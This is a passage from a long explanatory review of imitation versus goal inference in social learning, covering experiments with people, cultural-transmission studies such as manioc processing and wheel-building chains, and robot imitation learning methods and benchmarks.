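On day 1, someone who wanted perch would have taken B, so the mentor must want trout or carp. On day 2, the mentor took A instead of B, which makes sense only if it wanted trout. The goal inferrer in this example assumes a 20% chance that the valuable fish changes overnight, so the next morning the probabilities are 80% for trout and 10% each for perch and carp. The mentor's choice of C then rules out perch, so the probability of trout rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

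The copier in the table keeps a running value for each boat. When the mentor chooses a boat, its value moves 30% of the way towards 1, and the value of the boat the mentor passed over moves 30% of the way towards −1. Boat C comes out ahead because the mentor chose it twice.

On day 4, the participant chooses between A and C. The valuable fish may have changed overnight again, so the goal inferrer's probabilities are now 72% for trout, 10% for perch and 18% for carp. The chance of landing the valuable fish is therefore 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.10 ≈ 60% with A and 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.72 ≈ 29% with C. The copier chooses C, and so does a one-step copier, since C was the mentor's latest choice. But the mentor chose C only because the better boat was unavailable.

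### When inferring the goal earns more

Before testing anyone, Levy and colleagues simulated these strategies in games with different rates of change and different odds. Goal inference clearly beat the copier with running values only when the valuable fish changed every 5 to 10 days. In a very stable game, that copier did about as well, because the mentor always took the best boat when it was available, the middling one only when the best was missing, and never the worst, so a tally over many days ranked the boats correctly. When the valuable fish changed very often, neither strategy did well, because the mentor's choices were out of date by the time the learner could use them.

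By contrast, goal inference had its largest advantage over one-step copying in the most stable games, and this advantage shrank steadily as changes became more frequent. A one-step copier never builds up a ranking, however long the game stays the same. Goal inference did better against both kinds of copying when each boat's catch was more predictable.

So whether goal inference becomes more useful as the world changes more depends on how much the copier remembers, whether the inferred goal stays current long enough to act on, and what changes. In this game, the valuable fish and the available boats changed, but each boat kept catching the same fish, and participants knew which.

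These simulations also make the slot-machine results harder to interpret. If participants were one-step copiers, goal inference had less of an advantage in volatile blocks, yet they shifted towards it in those blocks. We wouldn't expect that shift from people comparing how much each strategy earns.

### Ten times the reward

Levy and colleagues tested whether people save the effort of inferring goals for choices that matter. Research on people learning alone suggested that they might, because people plan more carefully for larger rewards when planning helps. Half of the blocks in the fishing game were "festival days", on which a valuable fish earned ten times as much. The valuable fish changed every six or seven days, a rate that favoured goal inference in the simulations.

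The researchers recruited 300 people and kept data from 226, after excluding those who did very badly or repeatedly failed questions about the rules and losing five people's data to a server fault. On the diagnostic choices, participants picked the goal inferrer's boat 62% of the time on average. The other 38% isn't a measure of copying, because someone who wasn't paying attention would pick each boat half the time. But a mixture of goal inference and one-step copying explained choices across the whole game better than either did alone.

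Higher stakes made no detectable difference. The estimated weight on goal inference was 0.64 on ordinary days and 0.63 on festival days. Given the reported uncertainty, higher stakes are unlikely to have increased goal-based choices by more than about five percentage points. However, the sums were small. The largest possible bonus was $3.50, so by a rough calculation even a festival fish was worth only about 13 cents.

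Levy and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that inferring the goal was too easy to be worth avoiding. Participants could see what each boat caught and had only three fish to consider. If such simple inferences take people no effort, copying can't save them any. A harder version, with more possible goals or less obvious odds, would test this. Alternatively, people may weigh effort against reward only when they learn alone. The researchers consider this less likely, but note that in Charpentier and Wu's study, larger rewards also failed to change how people balanced their own experience against watching others.

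### The price of flexibility

The expectation that people economise on goal inference is part of a wider framework from Wu, Vélez and Cushman (2022). In *Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning*, they propose that people can learn from others in several formats, and that the more flexible ones take more computation. If your neighbour drives past the nearest supermarket to one across town, you could go there too, conclude that the far shop must be better, or work out that your neighbour wants fresh fish and believes only that shop sells it. If that shop closes, you need the last inference to know what to look for elsewhere.

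Uchiyama, Tennie and Wu (2023), in *Model-Based Assimilation Transmits and Recombines World Models*, write the formats as:

- copying actions: P(my action) ∝ P(their action)
- inferring values: P(value | action) ∝ P(action | value) × P(value)
- inferring beliefs and rewards: P(beliefs, rewards | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs, rewards) × P(beliefs, rewards)

An observer can copy a neighbour without inferring anything about the neighbour's mind. An observer who infers values has to estimate how likely the neighbour's trip to the shop would be if the shop were better or worse. Inferring both beliefs and rewards requires making this estimate for every combination of the two.

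The "exchange" in the name refers to people's ability to turn one format into another. For example, someone can copy a recipe for years and later work out why it includes a step. Vélez, Wu and Cushman (2022) argue in *Representational exchange in social learning* that people can gain causal insight this way. In a teaching experiment reported in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025), people more often passed on procedures when the environment was stable, and goals and causes when it varied.

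Emulation may not always take more effort than copying. Copying is easy in a choice task because the learner only has to press the same button. Copying an unfamiliar movement means working out how to produce it with one's own body, which may take more effort than finding another way to open a jar. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that apes are hard to fit into the framework, since they tend to emulate and rarely copy new actions. If emulation always took more effort, we would expect apes to copy more than they emulate.

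### Building a map by copying

Uchiyama and colleagues suggest that learners can get some of the flexibility of goal inference without the effort, through what they call model-based assimilation. A learner copies someone's actions, encounters places and results it wouldn't have come across alone, and learns from these experiences in the ordinary way. For example, if you follow a colleague's route to work, you also learn where the streets lead and can later use them to get to the dentist, without ever considering what your colleague believed about the streets.

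Uchiyama and colleagues propose that people learn more this way than chimpanzees do, which would help explain why people copy so much. Their argument relies on chimpanzees being poor at understanding causes and combining ideas. That fits some studies, but Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees stopped using the useless hole when they could see inside the box, so the difference between the species is probably one of degree. Uchiyama and colleagues did not test the proposal on people or chimpanzees.

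In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on simulated learners. The learners moved around a grid of 100 squares with walls and four reward sites, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points on average. Each trip started near the centre and ended when the learner found a reward or had made 40 moves. The learner lost a point for every move without a reward. An expert moved around the same grid for the first ten trips, and the learner was alone for the next ten.

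All the learners kept a value for each move from each square and updated it using the reward they got and the value of the best next move. This is slow without a map. If a reward is five moves away along a corridor, the learner needs five trips before the value of the first move reflects it. Learners with a map also remembered where each move led and replayed these memories between real moves, which updated the values of earlier moves much faster.

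Some learners had no access to the expert. Others learned from the expert in one of two ways. "Followers" combined their own preferences with a tendency to step towards the expert's last position. "Bonus copiers" raised the value of whatever move the expert made from each square. Neither inferred what the expert wanted or believed.

| Learner | With the expert | Expert gone, nothing else changed | Expert gone, two rewards swapped |
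|---|---|---|---|
| Follower without a map | Better than solitary learners | Fell below solitary learners without a map | Collapsed |
| Follower with a map | Better than solitary learners | Kept improving and did best | Dropped, then recovered |
| Bonus copier without a map | As good as the expert | Stayed about the same | Dropped at first |
| Bonus copier with a map | As good as the expert | Stayed about the same | Dropped, then recovered |

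In another experiment, Keßler and colleagues moved the starting squares after the expert left. The performance of the follower without a map collapsed again, while that of the other social learners dipped briefly or not at all. Social learners with a map continued to outperform solitary learners with one, and their maps were more like the expert's. This is good evidence that copying can give a learner a better map, at least in a simulation.

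It is weaker evidence that copying fails without a map. Bonus copiers without a map still did well after the expert left, and they arguably came closer to copying actions than the followers did, since they learned which move the expert made in each situation. The followers were more like the bumblebees that walked behind a demonstrator. Followers without a map also ignored walls when judging how to get closer to the expert, so they may have spent many moves bumping into walls.

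The researchers also chose most of the social learners' settings to maximize earnings over the ten trips with the expert, but chose the solitary learners' settings to do well over all twenty trips. The follower without a map may therefore have collapsed partly because most of its settings were not chosen for trips without the expert. The follower with a map had the same disadvantage and still did best, so the map evidently made up for it.

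### Does generalisation need an inferred goal?

In simulations by Keßler and colleagues, learners with a map adapted to new rewards and new starting points without inferring anyone's goal. These results are a counterexample to the claim that a learner must infer the goal to generalise from a demonstration.

But the learners could also find out what was valuable by collecting the rewards themselves. After the swap, the social learners did worse at first, and those with a map recovered as they found out where the rewards now were. Participants in the fishing game couldn't do this because they learned their earnings only at the end of a block. They already knew what every boat caught, which is equivalent to having a perfect map, but they had to infer from the mentor's choices which fish to go for.

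As with the hinged jar, a learner that plans needs to know both what its actions will lead to and which results are good. Inferring a goal can help only with judging which results are good, and the learner often knows that already. Goal inference matters more when the learner can't see whether something worked or when trial and error is impractical. It also matters when the demonstrator wants something different from the learner. The expert and the learners on the grid valued the same rewards, but a copier with different preferences would have gone to the wrong ones until it learned from its own experience.

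The simulated learners also had ten trips with the expert. According to *Learning from other minds*, people can draw flexible inferences from a single observation, and models of social learning need to represent how hidden mental states cause actions. If the expert had passed a nearer reward to reach a farther one, a bonus copier would have learned about a single route from that trip, while an observer who understood the expert's reason could have used that knowledge from any square on a familiar grid.

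Keßler and colleagues acknowledge that they never moved the walls and included no learner that inferred goals, so their simulations can't show which strategy generalises better. New walls would make the task harder for copiers, whose routes might be blocked, and also for goal inferrers, because knowing which reward the expert wanted doesn't reveal a route around them.

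## Transmission studies: when copying beats understanding

In Keßler and colleagues' simulations, learners found out on every trip whether a copied route still led to a reward. But people often have to learn skills whose mistakes take years to show. Joseph Henrich, who studies how human culture evolves, argues that in such cases people do better to copy faithfully than to trust their own understanding. Researchers have tested parts of this argument by interviewing people who make traditional tools and by running transmission chains, in which each person learns from the one before.

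### Manioc and slow poisoning

Henrich's best-known example is cassava (manioc), whose bitter varieties grow well in poor soil but contain cyanide. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces his account of how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon make the roots safe. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

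Suppose a Tukanoan mother decides that the purpose of processing manioc is to remove the bitter taste, and experiments with leaving steps out. She would find that boiling alone removes the bitterness and prevents vomiting and diarrhoea. Years later, her family could develop goitre, nerve damage or paralysis of the legs. She would be unlikely to discover her mistake beforehand, because her neighbours' method prevents these illnesses, so she has rarely seen them. Even where they are common, people eat manioc for years before falling ill, which makes it hard to identify the food as the cause.

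This mother is a goal emulator who has inferred the wrong goal. If she had copied every step, her family would have been safe even though she didn't know what the steps were for.

Henrich also concludes that natural selection favoured people who had faith in inherited practices. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that manioc processing supports this. The early steps take the most work, and their benefits are obvious because they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. The final two-day wait takes little effort. Darna Dufour, who measured the cyanide at each stage, told Mercier and Morin that the wait also gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that Tukanoans prefer. A cook who only wanted good bread would therefore keep the step that removes the last of the cyanide.

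Mercier and Morin acknowledge that people may instead have copied the waiting first and learned to like the bread afterwards. They suggest testing this by asking people from various cultures to taste bread made both ways. Whatever the result, their objection is about why cooks keep the steps, and copying all of them would still protect a cook who didn't know why they mattered.

### When a step is worth copying

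A learner who can't tell whether a step matters should copy it if

chance that the step is needed × loss from omitting it > cost of the step

Suppose skipping a needed step loses the learner 100 units of payoff, and copying a step uses up 1 unit. If there is a 5% chance that the step is needed, skipping it has an expected loss of 5, so the learner should copy it. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected loss is only 0.5, so the learner should skip it. The break-even point is 1%.

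When each such step has a 5% chance of being needed, copying them all is still the best policy, even though 19 out of 20 do nothing and copying those would look pointless to someone who knew which they were. The effort a step takes matters just as much. If a step takes 25 units of effort, the learner should copy it only if the chance that it is needed is above 25%. This makes it less surprising that the most laborious steps in preparing manioc have visible benefits, while the one with a hidden benefit mostly involves waiting.

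The rule assumes that the learner can't find out by trying whether the step is needed. If the result of skipping it were obvious immediately, the learner could skip it once, at an expected loss of 5, and then copy it only if it proved necessary. With a 5% chance that the step is needed, this has a lower expected loss than always copying for anyone who will do the task at least six times, provided they can survive the loss. The case for copying manioc preparation therefore depends on the harm being delayed as well as serious.

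Understanding a practice could even make it less useful. Naskapi hunters in Labrador heated a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Henrich suggests that this made their movements hard for caribou to predict, since people are bad at choosing at random and tend to return to places where they have succeeded. A hunter who realised that the cracks predicted nothing would probably stop using them. Henrich's explanation needs evidence that hunters who followed the bones caught more caribou.

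### Bows and wheels

Bow making is a better-documented case of people using a technology they only partly understand. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes research by Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood among the Hadza of Tanzania, who get most of their meat by hunting with bows. Harris and Wood asked 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, how small changes would affect an arrow's speed or the noise of the shot. One question was whether the arrow would go faster if the string sat further from the bow.

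The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. Older men did not know more than younger ones, and some design choices seemed to follow custom rather than performance. So people can make effective bows and pass on the design with only partial knowledge of how the bows work. The interviews can't show how much understanding earlier bow makers needed to develop the design.

Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi studied improvement directly in an experiment published in 2019. French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. The speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass was. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and all but the first in each chain could see the previous person's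 last two designs and their speeds.

On the final attempt, the average speed rose from 124 metres an hour for the first person in a chain to 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. The students also took a ten-question test in which they predicted which of two wheels would be faster. The average score was 4.6 for the first person and 4.5 for the fifth. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but this made little difference to speed.

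These students saw only the previous person's settings and speeds, so they copied designs rather than movements. The experiment therefore compares copying with understanding, not imitation with emulation. It also differs from manioc preparation because students learned the speed of every wheel, so they could keep good changes and discard bad ones. Such selection is much harder when the harm takes years to appear, and Henrich's explanation for those cases relies on people imitating healthier and more successful families.

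### The case for technical reasoning

In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud (2020) argue that technology accumulates because people can reason about physical objects, an ability they call technical reasoning. Someone who has cut a tomato with a knife can work out that a saw will cut a board, because both tasks require moving something hard and sharp against something softer. No one could invent everything a society knows, but on this view each person must be able to understand a technique to learn or improve it.

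Osiurak and Reynaud add that much of this knowledge is hard to put into words. This is a good reply to the Hadza study, since a bow maker may have a feel for how far the string should sit from the bow without being able to answer questions about it. But it also means researchers need another way to find out what people understand.

Osiurak also questioned the test in the wheel experiment. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains that students comparing two wheels could answer "no difference", which was always wrong. Anyone who assumed all three answers were equally common would have lost about a third of the marks. Osiurak's team in Lyon repeated the experiment without that option and added a control group with no experience of the wheel. This time, understanding improved along with speed.

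Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg, described in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. Those who built faster wheels tended to write better theories, but did not score higher on the test. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels rather than comparing them. This criticism is reasonable, but the link between theories and speed doesn't show that understanding made the wheels faster. People may have written better theories because they had inherited faster wheels to learn from.

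To separate these possibilities, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex varied what participants could understand (*The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*). Some participants adjusted the weights on a virtual wheel and watched it roll. Others adjusted four unexplained sliders with the same payoffs as the weights. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the payoffs among the 20,736 possible settings, so there was no pattern to understand. Each experiment had 450 participants, with 30 chains of five in each condition. The maximum payoff was 40 pence per attempt.

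| Average gain in payoff per generation | Wheel visible | Sliders, same payoffs | Sliders, shuffled payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1.2 pence | 1.6 pence | 1.3 pence |
| Second experiment | 0.7 pence | 1.0 pence | 1.0 pence |

Payoffs rose even when they were shuffled, because people could keep a lucky setting and pass it on. This is the clearest evidence that a technology can improve without anyone understanding it. But understanding still helped. In the first experiment, people using sliders earned about 11 pence more per attempt when there was a pattern to find. Some of this was luck, because many people began with symmetrical settings, which worked well on the wheel. The second experiment removed that advantage by making one weight heavier and rewarding slow wheels, and the difference fell to about 4 pence, roughly what the chains with shuffled payoffs gained over four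 generations.

In the second experiment, the advantage came mainly from the first three generations. A rough idea of what works helps more when most designs are poor than when only fine adjustments remain. People who could see the wheel did no better than those given unexplained sliders, which counts against Osiurak and Reynaud's claim that technical reasoning is a specialised ability.

Other critics accept that technical reasoning matters but doubt that it is unique to humans or necessary for technology to accumulate. *Where does the elephant come from? (2020)* argues that Osiurak and Reynaud underestimate the role of deliberate teaching. By contrast, *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning* argues that people need causal understanding even to reproduce how someone else uses a tool.

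This disagreement is partly about what a learner has to understand. A Tukanoan girl needs to understand how a grater works to grate manioc properly, but she doesn't need to know that grating helps remove cyanide. Learners may need technical reasoning to carry out each step, but copying preserves a sequence of steps that nobody could justify.

### Do learners need to see the actions?

If copying preserves technology, people may not need to copy actions. Caldwell and Millen (2009), in *Social learning mechanisms and cumulative cultural evolution*, organised 700 people into 70 small groups to make paper aeroplanes. They varied whether people could watch others at work, see the finished planes or receive teaching. Any one of these was enough for improvements to accumulate.

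A finished paper plane shows most of its folds, just as the towers that children copied showed their legs and joints. Wasielewski (2014), in *Imitation Is Necessary for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in an Unfamiliar, Opaque Task*, asked groups to build devices from reed and clay that could support a weight, and found that imitation was necessary. The two results are compatible if learners need to see the actions only when the product doesn't show how it was made. But people also know paper planes better than reed-and-clay devices, so familiarity could explain the difference.

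*Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a study of basket making, supports a similar limit on emulation. It argues that someone who finds a discarded tool beside the remains of food can work out what the tool was for and how to make another, but that this is less plausible when the causes are harder to see. Early human tools may have been simple enough to reconstruct this way. But a loaf of manioc bread gives no sign that the dough sat for two days.

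### Fidelity and accumulation

In 2012, Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland used a mathematical model to examine how accurate transmission has to be for culture to accumulate. People in the model could invent new traits, modify or combine old ones, and lose traits by failing to pass them on. Small improvements in accuracy could lead to cumulative culture. Modifying and combining traits mattered less, and their effects depended on the accuracy of transmission.

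A simpler calculation shows why a small improvement can matter so much. Suppose a group invents one technique per generation from scratch, and another for every 20 it already has by combining them. The number of techniques levels off when inventions balance losses:

number of techniques = 1 / (share lost per generation − 0.05)

If the group loses 10% of its techniques each generation, it ends up with 20, and if it loses 6%, it ends up with 100. If it loses only 4%, combining techniques produces new ones faster than the group forgets old ones, so the number grows without limit.

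Experiments fit the general prediction. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that culture is more likely to accumulate when people can use teaching or language, and in larger or partially connected groups. But fidelity in these models means only that a technique survives transmission. Emulators could achieve this too when they can work out how to make a product by examining it. The models also count techniques regardless of whether they still suit the environment.

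### Rogers' paradox

The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that copying can spread through a population without making it any better off. In a simple version, the right behaviour is worth 10. Individual learners always find it but lose 4 in learning it, leaving 6. Copiers lose nothing and imitate a random member of the previous generation. The environment has a 10% chance of changing each generation, and a change makes all old behaviours worthless.

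A copier succeeds if the environment has stayed the same and the person copied was right. Individual learners were always right, but copiers were right only some of the time. If *q* is the share of copiers and *r* is their average chance of being right, then

*r* = 0.9 × (1 − *q* + *qr*)

| Share of copiers | Copier's chance of being right | Copier's average payoff | Individual learner's payoff |
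|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 90% | 9.0 | 6 |
| 50% | 82% | 8.2 | 6 |
| 83% | 60% | 6.0 | 6 |
| 95% | 31% | 3.1 | 6 |

Copying spreads while it is more beneficial than individual learning, but as copiers become more common, they increasingly imitate other copiers, whose information may be out of date. Copiers stop spreading when they make up 83% of the population. Everyone then gets an average benefit of 6, the same as if nobody had copied.

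The result depends on people sticking to one strategy. Suppose everyone copies first and learns individually only if the copied behaviour fails. Everyone then ends each generation with the right behaviour, and individual learning reduces their payoff by 4 only when the environment changes, so the average payoff is 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 9.6.

But people can only do this if they notice that the copied behaviour has failed. The Tukanoan mother can't, because the manioc no longer tastes bitter and nobody is sick. Slow feedback makes faithful copying more valuable while a tradition works, but also makes it harder to notice when the tradition has stopped working.

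### When copying fails

Manioc shows how copying can become wasteful or dangerous when the environment changes. People usually just boil varieties that are low in cyanide. A family that moved from a place with bitter manioc to one with only these varieties could keep spending hours a day on unnecessary processing. A family that moved the other way and kept only boiling its manioc could slowly poison itself. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people often need to know why a technique works to adapt it to new materials or tasks. But that knowledge has to be correct, and a family that thought bitterness was the only problem would still make the wrong change.

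Copying also fails when the demonstrator is wrong and the learner can't tell. In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* (2025), Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues gave people a written theory about the wheel before five practice attempts. Each group had 40 people, and a control group received no theory.

| Theory received | Ended with that theory | Control group members who ended with it |
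|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45% | 0% |
| Partly correct, about distance from the axle | 63% | 43% |
| Partly correct, about the centre of mass | 45% | 18% |
| Misleading | 30% | 0% |

People were about as willing to change their first design after receiving the misleading theory as after receiving the correct one. They then tried as many different designs as the control group, but concentrated on designs that fitted the theory. The misleading theory did not make their final wheel reliably slower than the control group's, so its effect on beliefs was clearer than its effect on performance. Passing on explanations instead of procedures can cause the same problem, because a wrong explanation can still determine what the people who inherit it try next.

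Engineers can get stuck this way even when they are trying to improve a design. Derex and colleagues describe early aircraft turbines whose blades were attached in a way that overheated the disc holding them. This forced engineers to use a heavier, more expensive and less reliable steel. They took almost a decade to solve the problem by attaching the blades further from the hot part.

People can also keep a useful custom after they stop needing it. An analysis of 4,578 traditional recipes found that people in hotter climates used more spices, especially those that kill bacteria best. Henrich takes this as evidence that spicing food developed partly as protection against contaminated meat. If so, cooks with refrigerators need spices less, but many still like the taste. People may keep a practice because they enjoy the result, whether or not it still protects them, as Mercier and Morin suggest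 for manioc bread.

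## Robots and other artificial imitators

Engineers who teach robots by demonstration must also decide whether the robots should copy actions or pursue goals. György Gergely, who helped run the head-touch experiment, discussed this choice with roboticists in 2003. Much of their work on imitation was then about the correspondence problem, which is how to find the motor commands that reproduce a movement the robot has seen. In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, Gergely argued that solving this problem alone would produce a robot that imitated anyone who moved. Some patients with damage to the front of the brain behave like this, compulsively copying an experimenter's gestures.

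Gergely advised roboticists to give robots a built-in way of relating actions to goals and circumstances, so that a robot could decide when to copy a method and when only to reach the goal. He doubted that a network could learn to do this without built-in ideas of goals and efficiency, but thought it was worth trying. Later experiments weakened his evidence from the head-touch task, but roboticists would still face the question of when a robot should copy a method even if infants did not imitate rationally.

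He also warned against equating efficiency with distance. In one experiment, 12-month-olds watched a rectangle squeeze through a narrow gap, the only way to reach a circle. A wider gap then appeared further away. Infants looked longer when the rectangle still squeezed through the narrow gap, so they seem to have expected it to take the longer, easier route. A robot that measured only distance would have predicted that the rectangle would keep using the narrow gap.

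### Fitting a policy or inferring a reward

In behavioural cloning, engineers record pairs of situations and actions, then fit a policy that predicts the action from the situation with as little error as possible. The result resembles a child's action copying, but a child can copy a puzzle-box routine after a few demonstrations, while cloning usually takes hundreds or thousands per task, according to *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025). People often record the demonstrations by steering the robot itself, which avoids the correspondence problem that a child has to solve. A child may also copy more when the demonstrator is watching or has called the activity "daxing", whereas a cloned policy has no such motives and ordinarily learns to predict useless steps along with the rest.

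Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make the demonstrator's behaviour close to optimal, then finds a policy that earns a high reward. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes this as asking "why" an expert acts instead of "how". The method resembles a child's goal inference, but a child can work out that an adult wants raisins without wanting any, whereas the robot is normally trained to maximise the reward it infers. Children also know a lot about what people tend to want, while engineers have to specify which reward functions the robot can choose from. Finding the policy by reinforcement learning can take thousands or millions of practice steps.

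Cloned policies also suffer from what *Beyond Mimicry* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues, 2026) calls compounding errors. A small mistake takes the robot into a situation the demonstrator never met, where its next action is likely to be worse. If a robot has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each step, it will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

The word "emulation" can be confusing in this literature because some researchers use it for something closer to what most psychologists call imitation. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) uses it for reproducing a demonstrator's actions and outcomes without modelling the intention, and Gavenski and colleagues associate it with mimicry.

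### Learning from the wrong cue

A cloned policy can predict the demonstrator's actions well and still fail when it controls the robot. In 2019 Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called one cause of this "causal confusion". In their example, a car's dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on recordings of the drive can learn to brake when the light is on rather than when a pedestrian is ahead.

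If each stop lasts 50 video frames and the dashboard brake light lags one frame behind the brake, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong for only two frames per stop, the first frame and the one just after the end. But a car that followed this rule would never start braking, because its own light would never come on. Hiding the dashboard would make the recorded braking harder for the policy to predict, but it would make the car safer on the road.

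This differs from overimitation, in which a child who taps a box before opening it is copying something the adult did on purpose. The driver never used the light to decide when to brake, so the policy has learned the right action but the wrong trigger for it. It has no social motive or belief about the driver.

Animals can sometimes avoid this kind of mistake by distinguishing what they observe from what they cause. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) describes rats that learned that a light came before both a noise and food. When the rats made the noise themselves by pressing a lever, they searched for food less than when they only heard it. A policy fitted to recordings has no comparable experience of causing the light to come on.

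People can also point out what matters. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a method in which demonstrators place physical markers on relevant objects and explain the task in words. The robot needs the markers and explanations only during training. They partly serve the same purpose as ostensive cues for a child, and can fail in a similar way if the demonstrator forgets an important object or mentions an irrelevant one.

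Similar shortcuts can make a robot seem to follow instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without any instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. The scenes alone were nearly enough to predict what to do. The second policy's score is therefore poor evidence that it used its instructions, though this doesn't prove that it ignored them.

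### The Imitator Game

Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, built a benchmark that compares robots on increasingly different versions of a demonstrated task. A robot receives a video of a person doing something and has to do the same in its own scene. For example, the person might make tea with a tea bag:

| Level | The robot's scene | What the robot can still reproduce |
|---|---|---|
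| Same scene | The same objects in the same places | The movement |
| Rearranged | The tea bag is in front instead of on the right | The final state of the objects |
| Similar object | Loose tea leaves instead of a tea bag | The task of making tea |
| Different kind of object | Matcha powder, which needs mixing instead of steeping | The purpose, a hot drink |

Zhou and colleagues relate these levels to mimicry, end-state emulation, goal-directed imitation and analogical transfer, but do not claim that robots use the same mental processes. When the scene is the same, copying and emulation both work, so success doesn't show which was used. When the scene is rearranged, the robot must emulate the result, because the original movement would miss the tea bag. With loose leaves, it must emulate the result and also change its method. Only the matcha case requires something like goal emulation, because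 the original result is impossible. Even then the goal is ambiguous, because someone who makes tea may not want matcha.

The dataset has more than 20,000 paired episodes, about 11,700 with real robots and 10,000 in simulation. They cover more than 50 tasks in settings such as homes, restaurants and laboratories. Zhou and colleagues trained nine models, some in several versions, and tested them on five tasks from the training set and five new ones. Four of the models received a written description of the video, and the other five used the video itself. In simulation, the success rates across all four levels were:

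| Model (input) | Trained tasks | New tasks, no further training | New tasks, 10 robot demonstrations only | New tasks, earlier training plus 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (text) | 29% | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| RDT-1B (text) | 43% | 7% | 35% | 21% |
| GR00T-N1.6 (text) | 51% | 3% | 21% | 67% |
| π0.5 (text) | 73% | 9% | 80% | 85% |
| UniSkill (video) | 75% | 7% | 27% | 59% |
| XSkill (video) | 79% | 10% | 35% | 73% |
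| Diffusion Policy (video) | 67% | 7% | 13% | 54% |
| VQ-BeT (video) | 52% | 13% | 35% | 23% |
| ACT (video) | 81% | 2% | 76% | 84% |

The last three rows are for the versions that used the DINOv2 image encoder. No version exceeded 13% on new tasks without further training. Zhou and colleagues tested four of the models on real robots, where XSkill reached 29%.

These low scores don't show that the models failed to infer the goal. The written descriptions included the person's intention, the layout and the sequence of steps, so π0.5 didn't have to infer the goal from the video, yet it succeeded on only 9% of new tasks in simulation and about 4% on real robots. Many of the failures on real robots came from clumsy movements, such as closing the gripper too early or not lifting an object high enough. A child who understood that the adult wanted the lid off could also fail because their grip was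 too weak.

Zhou and colleagues report that performance was stable over the first three levels and collapsed at the fourth. This describes the real robots, whose success human judges scored from video:

| Real robots | Same scene | Rearranged | Similar object | Different kind of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks after 10 demonstrations: π0.5 | 44% | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| New tasks after 10 demonstrations: XSkill | 53% | 57% | 56% | 29% |
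| New tasks after 10 demonstrations: ACT | 37% | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| New tasks after 10 demonstrations: Diffusion Policy | 33% | 37% | 29% | 25% |
| New tasks after 10 demonstrations: average | 42% | 42% | 39% | 29% |
| Trained tasks: average | 54% | 55% | 54% | 39% |
| New tasks, no further training: average | 21% | 21% | 17% | 22% |

"Collapse" is too strong a word for the drop. On new tasks after 10 demonstrations, most of the drop came from XSkill, and the average for the other three models fell only from 33% to 29% between the last two levels. On trained tasks, XSkill fell less than the others, from 63% to 57% compared with about 51% to 33%. Without further training, the models did no worse with a different kind of object than in the same scene.

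In simulation, the hardest level was the similar object. Average success on trained tasks was 48% there, compared with 63% for a different kind of object. Zhou and colleagues say this is probably because they had also switched which arm the robot needed for the similar object, and because the robot could often handle the different kind of object much as it had handled other objects in training.

The fourth level is also hard to treat as a test of goal emulation because the training for each task included robot demonstrations at every level. A policy tested on matcha after this training had already received recordings of a robot preparing matcha and could succeed by cloning them. The row for new tasks without further training is the best test of learning a goal from the video, because the models had no such recordings for those tasks, but success was too low at every level to reveal much.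 Each task also had only one substitute object, so the fourth level depends on just ten substitutions.

The models used the demonstration. When Zhou and colleagues showed them a video of a similar task instead of the correct one, success on trained tasks in simulation fell from 81% to 31% for ACT and from 67% to 3% for Diffusion Policy. After a video of an unrelated task, ACT still completed the task the scene was set up for 30% of the time, so it had partly learned to recognise the task from the objects in front of it.

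### A robot that infers the goal first

Zandonati and colleagues built a system that separates working out the goal from carrying it out. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, examines one to three demonstrations and writes short programs that might describe the demonstrator's intention, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". For each program, a planner works out how someone with that intention could have acted, and the system scores the program by how sensible it makes the demonstration. The model then uses the scores to revise its programs. In a new scene, the robot plans new movements to carry out the best program.

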